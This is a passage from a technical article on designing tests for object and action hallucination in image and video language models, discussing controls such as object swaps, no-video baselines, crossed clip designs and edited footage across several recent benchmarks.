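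Khayatan and colleagues conclude that these errors come more from learned associations than from poor vision, because the models did well on present and random objects. But rejecting a statue at a baseball game takes much less visual skill than rejecting a cap. The object detector they used to list what was in the photograph had also detected a cap, which a later check removed, so something in the scene may have looked like one.

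The original question is still necessary, especially for judging methods meant to reduce hallucination. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods that adjust a model's word scores by contrasting them with scores from an altered input.

| Method | Present objects accepted | Absent objects accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.4% | 8.1% | 83.1% |
| SID | 78.3% | 8.9% | 84.7% |
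| AvisC | 76.0% | 7.0% | 84.5% |

SID has the highest accuracy in the table, but it made the model accept more objects of both kinds. Only AvisC improved results for both kinds, as should happen when a model uses the image better.

### Separating context from resemblance

The 28 points that remain after subtracting the bumper sticker rate still reflect both context and resemblance. A carrot suits a kitchen, but it also looks more like a potato than a bumper sticker does, particularly when a hand covers half of the potato. *ORIC* (2025), a benchmark of objects in unexpected settings, has the same problem. For a rural photograph with a cow, it replaces POPE's question about a truck with one about a sheep. A sheep fits the scene better than a truck, but it also looks more like a cow.

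Garlic is a useful replacement because people commonly peel it in kitchens and it looks little like a potato. If the model wrongly accepts garlic in 20% of clips, 12 of the 28 points probably don't come from resemblance. The carrot's other 16 points may come from its resemblance to a potato, or from people peeling carrots more often than garlic. To reduce that doubt, the tester should choose two replacements that are about equally common objects of the action.

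A fuller design would also include an object that looks like a potato but does not belong in a kitchen. Few such things can be peeled, so this works better with a broader action such as picking something up:

| | Looks like a potato | Looks different |
|---|---|---|
| Suits a kitchen | turnip | saucepan |
| Foreign to kitchens | stone | hubcap |

A model that accepts the turnip and the stone but rejects the saucepan is probably confusing similar shapes. If it accepts the turnip and the saucepan but rejects the stone, context is the better explanation. The disadvantage of "pick up" is that people pick up almost anything, so the verb itself doesn't create an expectation of any particular object. The saucepan also needs a careful check, since someone who is cooking may well pick one up.

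Some studies look inside the model to see whether it recognized the objects. *NoLan* (2026) tested LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder alone on the random POPE questions for which the full model had hallucinated an object. The encoder detected with high accuracy whether the object was present. On hallucinated answers, the full model's word probabilities were also closer to those it produced without the image. Both results suggest that the language model failed to use available visual information. But an encoder that can detect that an out-of-place object is absent may still confuse similar objects, such as a potato and a turnip.

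A test on photographs of building sites resembles the case of the visible but unused carrot. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a Qwen model had to judge whether a worker was in danger of being struck by an excavator. In one set of photographs, both the safe and the dangerous scenes contained a worker and an excavator. The model flagged 65 of the 70 dangerous scenes but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe ones. Probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, detected the worker in 96.4% of the images and the excavator in all of them, so the model is unlikely to have erred because it failed to recognize the objects. The paper attributes the errors to the model's association of the two objects with danger. But the model reported a hazard in 127 of the 140 photographs, and a general bias towards reporting hazards would also produce that result. To rule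 out such a bias, the test would need safe scenes with only one of the two objects, which play the same role as the bumper sticker.

### Missed frames

If a model answers the original question correctly, it probably received at least one useful frame, though it may have guessed. The tester can check for missed frames directly by repeating all three questions with more frames from the same clip. In a two-minute clip, 32 evenly spaced frames are almost four seconds apart, while 128 are less than a second apart. If the yes rate for the carrot falls from 36% to 20% and the rate for the bumper sticker stays at 8%, some of the original errors came from gaps between frames, which the model may have filled with what it expected.

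The number of frames needed depends on the clip. Yang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *INFACT*, tried between 2 and 32 frames on 500 videos and found that 16 gave most of the gain in accuracy. But on nine of the 30 long-video benchmarks that Song and colleagues tested, accuracy was still rising at 600 frames.

### The no-video control

Some wrong yes answers may not depend on the footage. A model may have learned from text that people peel carrots and answer yes for that reason. In the no-video control, the tester asks the same questions without the clip and tells the model to guess if necessary, because otherwise the sensible reply is that there is no video.

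When the model gets no footage, comparing its answers about the potato and the carrot shows how much the wording alone reveals about the correct answer. If it answers yes to 60% of the original questions and 20% of the swapped ones, it could get many pairs right without the video. Equal rates would mean that the object names give it little help.

If the carrot's yes rate rises from 15% without the footage to 36% with it, the clip has made the carrot more plausible, perhaps because it shows a kitchen or because the potato looks like a carrot. If the rate is 36% either way, and the model says yes to mostly the same questions, the footage probably has little influence on those answers. The comparison is rough, because a model may become more cautious when it has no video. An alternative is to show a blank video. On EgoSchema, a multiple-choice benchmark of first-person video, Piercy and colleagues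 found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 47.6% without video, 48.4% with a black screen and 80.6% with the real video. Guessing would give 20%.

Hsieh and colleagues used this kind of control to find absurd and ungrammatical captions in earlier image benchmarks. To build a better benchmark, SugarCrepe, they had ChatGPT write fluent false captions and had people remove any that were true of the image. They then scored each true caption and its false counterpart with the same plausibility and grammar programs. For every pair in which the true caption scored higher by some margin, they kept one in which the false caption scored higher by about the same margin.

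Both programs scored between 49% and 50% on the finished benchmark. The balancing guarantees roughly that result, and a different text-only program might still do better, as happened with FOIL. Models trained to reject altered captions provide more independent evidence of improvement. One model trained on replaced words scored 94.5% on that type of change in the old style of benchmark, almost matching people, but 88.3% in SugarCrepe. Its gain over ordinary training fell from 17 points to 4, which suggests it had mostly learned to spot badly written captions.

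A tester can balance object swaps in the same way. For each pair, such as potato and carrot, in which a text-only model assigns a higher probability to the true object, the set needs another in which the model assigns a higher probability to the replacement.

Recent video benchmarks have the weakness that Hsieh and colleagues found in image benchmarks. In *Watch Before You Answer* (2026), the text-only model GPT-OSS-120B scored 45.0% on VideoMME, a general video benchmark. Two older models that received the video, Video-LLaVA and Chat-UniVi-V1.5, scored 39.9% and 40.6%. Song and colleagues audited 115 benchmarks and found 35 on which a system without access to the frames beat a model with the video or came within five points of it. These are multiple-choice tests, where the wrong options can give the answer away. A single yes/no question gives fewer clues, so these figures don't show how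 much an object swap would reveal.

A model can still often answer from the wording alone when the question names what it asks about. In *DementiaCare-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on dementia care, Qwen3-VL-32B answered 94% of questions about a person's attributes correctly without any frames, because the question named the attribute. On questions about whether a caregiver had responded appropriately, it scored 50%, which is chance.

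A model can also score near chance on average when the wording of the questions strongly influences its answers. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2025) paired each of 300 questions with three images, one that matches the answer suggested by the wording and two that contradict it. Without the images, GPT-4o gave the right answer for 92% of the matching images and none of the others, an average of about 31%. With the images, it was right on 66% of the contradictory ones, while people were right on 98%. A tester who swaps objects should likewise check the text-only answer to each question, because a total of 50% could combine clips where the wording favours the true object with clips where it favours the replacement.

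Some benchmark builders use the control as a filter. *Kairos* (2026) had five models answer each four-option question without the video and dropped the question if at least three were right. This removed 19,430 of 25,707 questions. Independent guessing would have removed only about 10%, so most of the removed questions contained clues to their answers. The same rule would not work for yes/no questions, because guessing alone would remove half of them.

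Other benchmarks seem to pass the control without such losses. On *SuperMemory-VQA* (2026), which tests memory of first-person video, a text-only Qwen3-8B scored 23.8%, slightly below the 25% expected from guessing. That is encouraging, but one small model may miss clues in the text that a stronger one would use.

### MoHallBench: the same object with a different action

In MoHallBench's object-action task, Chen and colleagues reverse the object swap by keeping the object and changing the action. For example, they ask whether someone washed a cup when the person did something else with it. They counted how often people perform each of 33 actions on each of 38 objects in Charades, a collection of videos of everyday activities. The true action in each clip is unusual for the object, while the false one is common.

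The benchmark also covers actions that suit a room, actions that usually follow one another, and actions that look alike. It has 11,306 clips and 40,493 questions. The clips average 8.3 seconds and each model received 32 frames, about four per second, so missed frames probably didn't cause most errors.

To detect yes-bias, Chen and colleagues ask each yes/no question in a plain and a negated form: "Does the video show ...?" and "Does the video show no one ...?" An object swap can use the same device:

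| Did the person peel a carrot? | Is it true that the person peeled no carrot? | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Both answers are right |
| Yes | Yes | Yes-bias, or the model ignored the word "no" |
| Yes | No | The model consistently treats the carrot as peeled |
| No | No | A lean towards no, or confusion about the negation |

They then average the accuracy on the plain and negated forms of the question. For an absent action, a model that always says yes gets the plain form wrong and the negated form right, so it scores 50%. Always saying yes therefore can't explain a score well below 50%.

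The test covered ten open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. InternVL3 averaged 83.6% on actions that occurred and 38.7% on those that did not. The best model on this task, Perception-LM, answered both forms of a question correctly only 36.8% of the time.

Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3-VL-8B more closely by sorting the absent actions according to how usual they are for the object.

| Share of the object's recorded actions | Plain question right | Negated question right | Average |
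|---|---|---|---|
| 5–28% | 70.8% | 43.8% | 57.3% |
| 28–51% | 60.4% | 50.0% | 55.2% |
| 51–74% | 33.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| 74–97% | 27.1% | 18.8% | 22.9% |

On the plain question, wrong yes answers rose from 29% for the least usual actions to 73% for the most usual. In the last row, the model must have got both forms of the question wrong for at least 54% of the actions, which could not happen if it simply always answered yes. These results are strong evidence that the model's answers follow what people usually do with an object.

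The published percentages are consistent with groups of only 48 actions, so small differences between rows mean little. Nearly all of the drop occurs between the second and third rows, and a steady decline is less certain than the overall drop. Errors in the answer key could also contribute to the drop, as they did with POPE's adversarial objects.

Pointwise mutual information, which measures how specifically an action goes with an object, gave an unexpected result. Among actions that are common for the object, Qwen3-VL-8B averaged 67.3% on those with the highest values, 21.9% on the middle group and 30.3% on the lowest. The model was better at rejecting actions closely tied to the object than general ones such as picking something up. Chen and colleagues suggest that a specific action requires stronger visual confirmation, while a general one seems plausible almost anywhere. Missing labels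 may also contribute, since someone who drinks from a cup has usually picked it up, whether or not an annotator recorded it.

If objects behave the same way, models may accept a bowl more readily than a carrot, so testers should report results for general and specific replacements separately.

Visual resemblance had at least as large an effect as habit. The same model's average fell from 61.5% to 12.5% as the absent actions came from clips that looked more like the true one. The model also tended to answer as if a familiar sequence had finished. When asked about a dive cut off before the diver reached the water, it averaged 80.4% when only the first tenth of the clip remained and 5.9% when half did.

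Nobody appears to have measured the same gradient by changing the object and keeping the action. Khayatan and colleagues compare only two levels, random and plausible, and ask about presence instead of actions. A tester could fill this gap by grouping replacement objects by how often people peel them, while keeping their resemblance to the true object about the same in every group.

### PVFH-Bench: questions that presuppose the object

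"Did the person peel the carrot?" suggests that there was a carrot, unlike "Did the person peel a carrot?" "Where did the person put the carrot after peeling it?" also presupposes that the person peeled it. Wang and colleagues built PVFH-Bench to study such questions, drawing on work by the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus. In 1975, Loftus showed that people who had answered a question presupposing an object were more likely to report later that they had seen it, even when it had not been there.

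Wang and colleagues used 258 photographs from MS-COCO and asked four questions about each. They asked about the visible newspaper, the absent but similar-looking magazine, and, as a control, another absent object such as a television. Questions about location presuppose that the object exists, and an answer counts as correct if it rejects that premise.

| Question | Object | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
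| Is the newspaper in the image? | present | 97.4% |
| Is the magazine in the image? | absent lookalike | 77.8% |
| Is the television in the upper or lower half? | ordinary absent object | 72.8% |
| Is the magazine in the upper or lower half? | absent lookalike | 43.5% |

The last two questions have the same form, so the 29-point difference between them comes from the choice of object. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to resemblance. But the control objects did not have to suit the scene, and a magazine fits a person reading on a bench better than a television does. Context may therefore account for part of the 29 points, just as resemblance may account for part of the carrot's 28.

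The 34-point fall from the second question to the fourth also has two possible causes. The fourth question presupposes the magazine, and both answers it offers are wrong. A model that follows instructions closely may choose one even if it has detected that there is no magazine. Asking "Is the magazine in the upper half, in the lower half, or not in the image?" would help separate these causes.

These averages cover ten models, five of which count twice because they were also tested with explicit reasoning, written out before the answer. Without those repeats, changing the ordinary object to a lookalike lowers the average score by about 27 points. With a second judge model, from a different company, the drop is 28 points. Human reviewers agreed with the original judge on 95.5% of 200 sampled answers and found one error among 114 objects labelled as absent, so faulty scoring is unlikely to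 explain the result.

Qwen3.5-Plus rejected the presupposed lookalike 74.8% of the time, while the smallest Gemma 3 model, with 4 billion parameters, did so only 1.9% of the time. Khayatan and colleagues found a similar effect when they asked about a detail of the plausible absent object, such as the logo on the baseball cap. Qwen2-VL-7B rejected 87% of these objects when asked whether they were present, but only 59% when the question assumed they were.

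Explicit reasoning made the problem worse. For the five models tested both ways, these were the average accuracies:

| Question | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Is the lookalike present? | 79.3% | 81.2% |
| Where is the ordinary absent object? | 84.7% | 74.4% |
| Where is the lookalike? | 60.9% | 40.2% |

On average, reasoning did not hurt performance when the question only asked whether the lookalike was there, but it did when the question presupposed an absent object. The loss was about twice as large for lookalikes as for other absent objects. In more than two thirds of the reasoning models' errors on presupposed lookalikes, the same model had correctly rejected the object when asked about it directly, so poor recognition alone cannot explain those errors.

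The written reasoning suggests how these wrong answers arise. When asked whether a licence plate was to the left or right of a street sign, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the image contained no licence plate. It then wrote that it had to answer the question, considered which nearby sign the user might mean, and replied that the plate was on the right.

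## Changing the footage and keeping the question

A model can answer both questions about the potato clip correctly through bias alone, by favoring the vegetable that people peel more often. Changing the object in the question can't rule this out if every question is about the same clip. The no-video control can reveal such a bias, but the model may rely on it more or less once it has footage. A more direct check is to ask the same two questions about a second clip, of someone peeling a carrot.

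### The crossed design

When both questions are asked about one clip of each vegetable, the right answer to each question is yes for one clip and no for the other.

| | Potato clip: potato? | Potato clip: carrot? | Carrot clip: potato? | Carrot clip: carrot? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Model that prefers potatoes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Model that always says yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

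A model that always says yes to the potato and no to the carrot passes every pair on the potato clips and none on the carrot clips, so it never completes a set of four. Testing on potato clips alone would give it perfect pair accuracy. Random guessing completes one set in 16 on average. Requiring all four correct answers is strict even for good models. A model that gets 90% of single questions right, with independent errors, completes only 66% of sets.

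The separate yes rates show how strong the preference is. Suppose an invented model gives these answers over many such sets:

| Yes answers | Potato clips | Carrot clips |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person peel the potato? | 95% | 40% |
| Did the person peel the carrot? | 15% | 70% |

The right object leads by 80 points on the potato clips but by only 30 on the carrot clips. If the preference for potatoes shifts the scores toward potatoes by the same number of points on both sets, the footage accounts for 55 points, the average of the two leads, and the preference accounts for 25, half the difference between them. Testing only the potato clips would have made the model seem much better at using the footage than it is.

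This comparison works only if the clips are otherwise similar. If the carrot clips are darker, the model may miss the carrots for that reason and seem biased toward potatoes. A tester can reduce the problem by using clips from the same kitchen and camera, or remove most of it by changing only the vegetable in the footage.

### When the second image comes from a search

In *Probing Image-Language Transformers for Verb Understanding*, Hendricks and Nematzadeh (2021) built an early version of this test from photographs. Their benchmark, SVO-Probes, keeps each sentence the same and pairs it with two images, one that matches and one that differs in the subject, verb or object. If the sentence describes a girl lying on grass, the second image might show a puppy lying on grass, a girl sitting on grass or a girl lying on a beach. The benchmark covers 421 verbs and has more than 48,000 image-sentence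 pairs.

The models had to judge whether each sentence matched each image. These are the results for the main model and for the variant with the best overall score:

| What differs | Main model: right image accepted | Main model: wrong image rejected | Best variant: right image accepted | Best variant: wrong image rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 94% | 40% | 87% | 60% |
| Verb | 94% | 28% | 86% | 46% |
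| Object | 94% | 52% | 86% | 74% |

Changed objects were the easiest to detect and changed verbs the hardest. For the main model, this order held whether the word combination was rare or common in the training captions. A model that passes an object swap may therefore still fail when the action changes.

But the images came from separate web searches. Moving the girl from grass to a beach changes most of the picture, while sitting her up may change only her posture, so part of the advantage for objects may come from larger visual differences between the photographs. Annotators confirmed that the second image did not fit the sentence, but it could still differ from the first in other ways.

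The benchmark also shows how a bias towards answering yes can distort a comparison between models. When Hendricks and Nematzadeh trained the main model on MS-COCO captions instead of noisier ones from the web, its average accuracy rose from 64% to 68%. Its acceptance of wrong images fell from 65% to 39%, but its acceptance of right ones also fell, from 94% to 75%. The new model was less biased towards yes, but its d′ fell from 1.15 to about 0.96, so by that measure it was no better at telling right images from wrong ones.

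Hendricks and Nematzadeh scored each image separately because a model that rates the right image 0.91 and the wrong one 0.90 ranks them correctly but accepts both. *Discovering Meaningful Units with Visually Grounded Semantics from Image Captions* (2025) uses SVO-Probes but scores the ranking, which misses this error. *Beyond Image-Text Matching* (2024) uses only the right image, hiding the verb and having the model fill it in.

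### Removing an object that belongs

Editing an image keeps most of the scene the same. To build *DO-Bench*, a benchmark of 124 scenes, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to create ordinary rooms and outdoor places, each with an unusual object away from the centre. They then erased an object that would normally belong there. A model asked whether each object is present should answer yes for the unusual object and no for the erased one. Five experts checked all the images.

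To test whether the unusual object was merely hard to see, the benchmark repeats the question on two closer views, one that includes the neighbouring objects and one of the object alone. Most models missed it less often in these views. But a close-up removes the scene that made the object unexpected, so the improvement may come from better visibility or from the loss of context. Enlarging the area around the hands in a video would have the same drawback.

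The benchmark also varies what it calls the contextual prior, in four steps. The first is a neutral question. In the other three, the prompt adds that the user suspects, believes or is certain of something that conflicts with the image, for instance that the unusual object is not there. These three measure how readily a model agrees with the user's stated belief, which is different from the effect of scene context, such as reporting a carrot because the scene is a kitchen. Only the neutral question about the erased object measures that effect directly.

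DO-Bench summarizes the answers in two scores. PerceptionAbility is 100% minus the average rate at which the model misses the unusual object in the two closer views. PriorRobust combines the error rates from the neutral question (e₀) to the most certain statement (e₃), separately for each object:

error = (½e₀ + e₁ + e₂ + ½e₃) ÷ 3

PriorRobust = 100% − (error on unusual object + error on erased object) ÷ 2

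The neutral question about the erased object therefore counts for one twelfth of PriorRobust and none of PerceptionAbility. Wang and colleagues plot its results but do not give it a separate score.

The last column below is calculated from the published precision and recall. It covers all four versions of the prompt, so it combines the effects of the scene and the stated belief. Some entries are ranges because the published figures for those models imply a slightly different mix of questions from the one described.

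| Model | Accuracy | PerceptionAbility | PriorRobust | Wrong yes to erased object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 93% | 91% | 15–19% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 88% | 85% | 3–4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85% | 89% | 81% | 6–8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion parameters) | 72% | 81% | 62% | 2–3% |
| InternVL2.5 (8 billion) | 70% | 85% | 66% | 15% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (7 billion) | 38% | 68% | 22% | 62% |
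| InstructBLIP (7 billion) | 29% | 89% | 8% | 93% |

The three proprietary models were far more robust to the stated beliefs than the open ones. Gemini did best on both diagnostic scores because it rarely missed the unusual object, but it accepted erased objects nearly five times as often as GPT-5.2.

InstructBLIP has a slightly higher PerceptionAbility than GPT-5.2, but that metric counts only missed objects, so a model that always says yes would get 100%. InstructBLIP accepted almost every erased object. PriorRobust is more informative about the older models. A model with perfect vision that always deferred to the prompt would score 17% on it, close to the scores of LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP.

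DO-Bench is not fully crossed, because it has no questions about the typical object before that object is erased. A correct "no" after the erasure might mean that the model detected the object's absence, or that it would have missed the object even if it were present.

### Replacing the object and asking all four questions

*SABRE* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used the complete crossed design on still images. Its SABRE-Prior benchmark has a context subset of 100 cases. In one case, an image generator makes a picture of a warehouse with a roll of masking tape on a shelf, and an editor replaces the tape with a bagel. The model must say whether each object is visible in each picture, and a case counts as correct only if all four answers are right.

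The table shows the share of correct answers. In each case, the tape represents the expected object and the bagel represents the unexpected one.

| Model | Tape in original | No bagel in original | No tape after edit | Bagel after edit | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 94% | 33% | 52% | 10% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 85% | 84% | 17% | 58% | 7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 97% | 62% | 7% | 88% | 4% |
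| Qwen 3.5 (27 billion) | 93% | 85% | 10% | 68% | 3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 67% | 3% | 82% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 97% | 82% | 0% | 86% | 0% |

Most models usually reported the new object, but they also reported the original object it had replaced. Gemini accepted the original object in every case and the new one in 86% of cases, so it often claimed that both were there.

These rates do not measure how often such errors happen in general. Lan and colleagues kept only candidates that Gemini 3.5 Flash got wrong, which largely explains its score of zero. The other five models were not used for selection, but cases that are hard for one model are often hard for others. At least four of the six models also ran with extended reasoning turned off, and all had to answer briefly.

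Resemblance is another possible cause, because the replacements were chosen to look like the originals in size, colour or outline. The crossed design partly checks for this. If resemblance were the only cause, models should mistake tape for a bagel about as often as they mistake a bagel for tape. GPT-5.4 wrongly reported the unexpected object in 33% of the original pictures and the expected one in 97% of the edited pictures. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 6% and 67%. Expectation therefore probably adds to the effect of resemblance, although the selection favoured cases with errors on the edited pictures, which must have widened the gap.

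### What an edit can give away

An edit can leave a blurred patch, a seam or a shadow without an object. If the unexpected object always appears in the edited version, a model can use these traces to guess the right answer. Edited video can contain more clues, because the edited area may also flicker or move unnaturally.

In DO-Bench, Wang and colleagues measured the visible traces of each removal and compared them with the number of wrong yes answers from ten models. For nine of the ten, stronger traces went with slightly fewer wrong answers, as one would expect if the traces revealed the removal, but none of the correlations was statistically significant. They also repeated the test on 50 real photographs with objects removed in the same way and found similar trends. SABRE's check with real photographs covers only 20 counting questions, so it provides little evidence about the tape and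 the bagel.

DualityVidQA, from *Taming Hallucinations* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025), applies the idea to video. It pairs real clips with edited versions in which something impossible or unexpected happens, such as rocks rising from a stream. Both versions have the same question and four answer options, but the correct option differs. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both.

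| Model | Real clip right | Edited clip right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 80% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 72% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (72 billion) | 96% | 63% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion) | 92% | 60% | 53% |
| Random answers | 24% | 24% | 5% |

The question and most of the scene stay the same, so a fixed preference for one option can't produce the right answer for both the original and the edited clip. But only about 10,000 of the 135,000 edited clips made for the project replace one object with another, as in a change from potato to carrot. The 600 test pairs are mostly about physical impossibilities, deformed objects and reversed causes, which are much more unexpected than a carrot in a kitchen.

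The team had several models vote on whether each object edit had worked. The supplement to *Taming Hallucinations* reports that many first-round edits had made no meaningful visible change, and the team filtered out about 30% of the samples. For the test set, three annotators and three expert reviewers filtered and corrected questions from about 2,000 candidate pairs. These checks find failed edits and bad questions, but they don't test whether a model can recognize an edited clip by its flaws. Some questions include the option that the video is normal, which a model could choose or reject just by detecting the edit.

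In *CounterVid*, Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by making both clips in each pair synthetic. They took one frame from a real clip and had a language model propose different actions that could follow from it. For each action, an image editor made a final frame, and a video generator filled in about three seconds between the two frames. The clips share their starting scene, objects and viewpoint, and differ only in the action. Because every clip is generated, a model can't find the right answer just by detecting that a clip is synthetic.

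The flaws of a particular clip might still give away the answer. For example, a generator may distort hands more when they pour than when they point. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that such shortcuts remain possible. Training on CounterVid raised the accuracy of InternVL3, a model with 9 billion parameters, from 54% to 74% on held-out questions. It also raised the model's score on EventHallusion, a benchmark of real videos, from 65% to 74%, which artefacts alone are unlikely to explain. Training only on contrasts between right and wrong answers to the same clip reached 72% on the held-out questions, so swapping the clips added only two points.

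Generated clips need the same checking as narrations. Evaluators judged the label correct in 88% of 300 sampled items, ambiguous in 7% and wrong in 5%. In 39 of the 46 items they flagged for any reason, the clip did not show the intended action. In one, the person was supposed to slide a sheet of graph paper, but the paper never moved.

When swapping objects, a tester could edit half of the sets from potato to carrot and the other half from carrot to potato, so that an edited clip is equally likely to show either vegetable. Another control is to replace the potato with a different potato. The clip then has traces of editing but the right answers stay the same, so any change in the model's answers must come from the edit itself or the new potato's appearance.

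### Unusual events in real footage

Real recordings of unusual events avoid editing artefacts. For *EventHallusion*, Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2024) collected clips from video platforms and kept an unusual event only if all three annotators agreed it was uncommon. In one clip, a car drives over a pedestrian crossing while several people stand in the traffic lane. The benchmark has 400 videos and 711 questions, including a group about everyday events.

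For clips that show something unusual throughout, the yes/no question asks about a more common event that would have fitted the clip but did not happen. For the everyday clips, it asks about a different common event. The right answer is no in both cases. GPT-4o was correct on 83% of the unusual clips and all of the everyday ones, and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 61% and 96%. People answered almost every question correctly. Two models were also tested on the objects in these clips and recognized them about as well as people did, so missing the objects probably did not cause most of their errors on events.

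The gap between unusual and everyday clips is consistent with models relying on expectations, but the two groups contain different scenes and questions. A model that always answered no would score 100% on both groups. ShareGPT4Video, which scored 11% and 7%, seems to have answered yes to nearly every question.

A model can also do well on a test made up only of unusual events by favoring unusual answers. When Huang and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen2.5-VL only on edited clips, its score on EventHallusion rose from 34% to 58%, but the share of DualityVidQA pairs it got right fell from 53% to 13%. The most likely explanation is that the model had learned to choose strange answers even for ordinary clips. Training on both the original and edited clips improved both results, from 34% to 49% on EventHallusion and from 53% to 71% on DualityVidQA.

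Scores on EventHallusion also vary widely between papers. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model with no extra training, Huang and colleagues report 34%, Cai and colleagues 49% and Poppi and colleagues 70%. Cai and colleagues combine the yes/no questions with free descriptions, which are much harder. The other papers may have combined or selected the questions differently.

### When each design is worth its cost

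Changing only the question is enough for a first comparison of many models if each object is the right answer about as often as it is the wrong answer across the set.

A crossed set of real clips is worth the extra work whenever a tester wants to claim that a model's answers depend on the footage. Having two people separately check both questions on the additional two-minute clip takes about eight minutes of combined work per set. Large collections of kitchen videos already contain many clips of people peeling potatoes and carrots, so the main difficulty is finding clips that match in other ways. For rare objects, there may be no second clip.

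Editing photographs is a cheap way to measure how strongly a scene suggests an object. Lan and colleagues estimate that 100 finished context cases cost $43 to $55 in model fees and take 1.5 to 2.9 hours of human work. Because a photograph shows only one moment, this method suits questions about which objects are present better than questions about actions.

Editing or generating video makes sense when the tester needs to know whether one object or action changed the answer and real clips differ in too many other ways. The edited clips for DualityVidQA took about 40,000 hours of processor time, or roughly 18 minutes each. CounterVid took about 3,000 hours for 26,000 training pairs, many of which reuse the same clips. A test of a few hundred sets would need much less computing, but people would have to check every clip, so it is sensible to run the crossed test on real footage first and edit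 video only if the result depends on differences between the clips.

Real footage of unusual events is most useful as a final check on findings from edited or generated footage. It is hard to find and rarely has a matching everyday clip, so it is poorly suited to measuring the effect of a single object.

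## What a good score leaves untested

Because an object swap keeps the action fixed, a model can pass every pair by recognizing objects without working out what the person does to them. Suppose someone washes a potato and drops it into a pot unpeeled. An invented model ignores the action and answers yes whenever the named object is in view:

| Question | Right answer | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
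| Did the person wash the potato? | Yes | Yes |
| Did the person wash the carrot? | No | No |
| Did the person peel the potato? | No | Yes |

The first two questions are an ordinary question pair, and the model gets both right. It fails only the third, which changes the verb. An unused carrot on the counter would also make this model fail, but a slightly better one, which identifies the object in the person's hands, would still pass. The crossed design doesn't help either if the person washes the vegetable in both clips.

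To test the action, a tester can add a changed verb to every set, much as Chen and colleagues did in MoHallBench with likely but absent actions. A better test applies the crossed design to the verbs, with one clip of someone washing a potato and another of someone peeling it. A model that assumes people peel potatoes will fail on the washing clip. Verbs need even more careful checking than nouns, because someone who washes a potato also holds and probably rubs it.

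### Nouns and verbs in EgoHOIBench

*Do Egocentric Video-Language Models Truly Understand Hand-Object Interactions?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tests models on changes to both the object and the action, using the same clips. Its benchmark, EgoHOIBench, has 29,651 clips from Ego4D, each with its narration. LLaMA-3-8B, a small language model from Meta, wrote ten false versions of each narration with a different noun and ten with a different verb. The model under test had to pick the true sentence out of eleven, once for nouns and once for verbs. Guessing would get each task right 9% of the time and both right less than 1% of the time.

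The three models in the test were all trained on first-person video. They turn the clip and each sentence into vectors and choose the sentence that best matches the clip. Because they don't write answers, yes-bias can't affect the result. The table also shows their scores after extra training.

| Model | Nouns | Verbs | Both right | Nouns, after training | Verbs, after training | Both right, after training |
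|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EgoVLPv2 | 63.4% | 36.1% | 26.4% | 64.1% | 44.4% | 32.4% |
| EgoVLP | 68.6% | 40.3% | 30.2% | 69.1% | 56.1% | 41.6% |
| LaViLa | 74.3% | 46.6% | 36.9% | 75.3% | 80.6% | 63.2% |

Before the extra training, LaViLa chose the wrong verb in about half of the clips where it chose the right noun. A test that changed only nouns would have missed all of those errors. In the earlier SVO-Probes tests, which used photographs, models also did worse on verbs than on nouns.

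Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to how these models arrange their vectors. In a plot of LaViLa's vectors, clips with the same noun lie closer together than clips with the same verb. Cutting grass looks much like watering grass and very unlike cutting an onion. Faulty questions may also explain some of the gap. The team removed synonyms but doesn't describe checking the false sentences against the footage, so some may be true. For example, "holds the frying pan" could be true of a clip narrated as "shakes the frying pan".

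The noun scores are little help in judging how much a model relies on context. Xu and colleagues told LLaMA to use words with clearly different meanings, to keep the choices easy. Those words may not suit the scene, and when they don't, relying on context helps the model, because a kitchen is more likely to contain a potato than a bicycle or a curtain. Testing for that reliance would require a noun task whose replacements suit each scene. The scores also depend on which language model wrote the alternatives. LaViLa scored 72.8% on nouns from GPT-4o and 62.3% on nouns from DeepSeek.

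### Learning to look or learning the test

The extra training, called EgoNCE++, uses altered sentences like those in the test. In ordinary training, a model learns to match each clip with its own caption and not with the other captions in the same batch. Those usually differ in both verb and noun, such as "opens a drawer" and "picks an egg", so recognizing the drawer is enough. Xu and colleagues added captions with one changed word to the comparison. For a clip v with true caption t, this part of the training raises the share

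e^(v·t) ÷ [sum of e^(v·t′) over the batch's captions + sum of e^(v·t′) over the altered captions]

where v·t measures how well the two vectors match. A second part pulls together clips that show the same kind of object, to protect the models' ability to recognize nouns. The training used 2.5 million clips, none of them from the benchmark.

LaViLa's verb score rose by 34 points, but its noun score rose by only one. Xu and colleagues suggest that nouns are harder to teach with altered captions because the training data contains about 7,000 nouns and 2,000 verbs, so a limited number of captions covers the nouns less well. They propose adding visual labels, such as boxes around objects. Another possible explanation is that ordinary training already contrasts many different nouns, so the altered captions added less new information. Some noun errors may also come from objects too small or too hidden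 to identify, which changing the captions would not fix.

It is less clear what the gain on verbs means, because LLaMA-3-8B wrote the false captions for both the training and the test. Xu and colleagues also built versions of the benchmark with two other language models:

| Writer of the false verbs | EgoVLP before | EgoVLP after | LaViLa before | LaViLa after |
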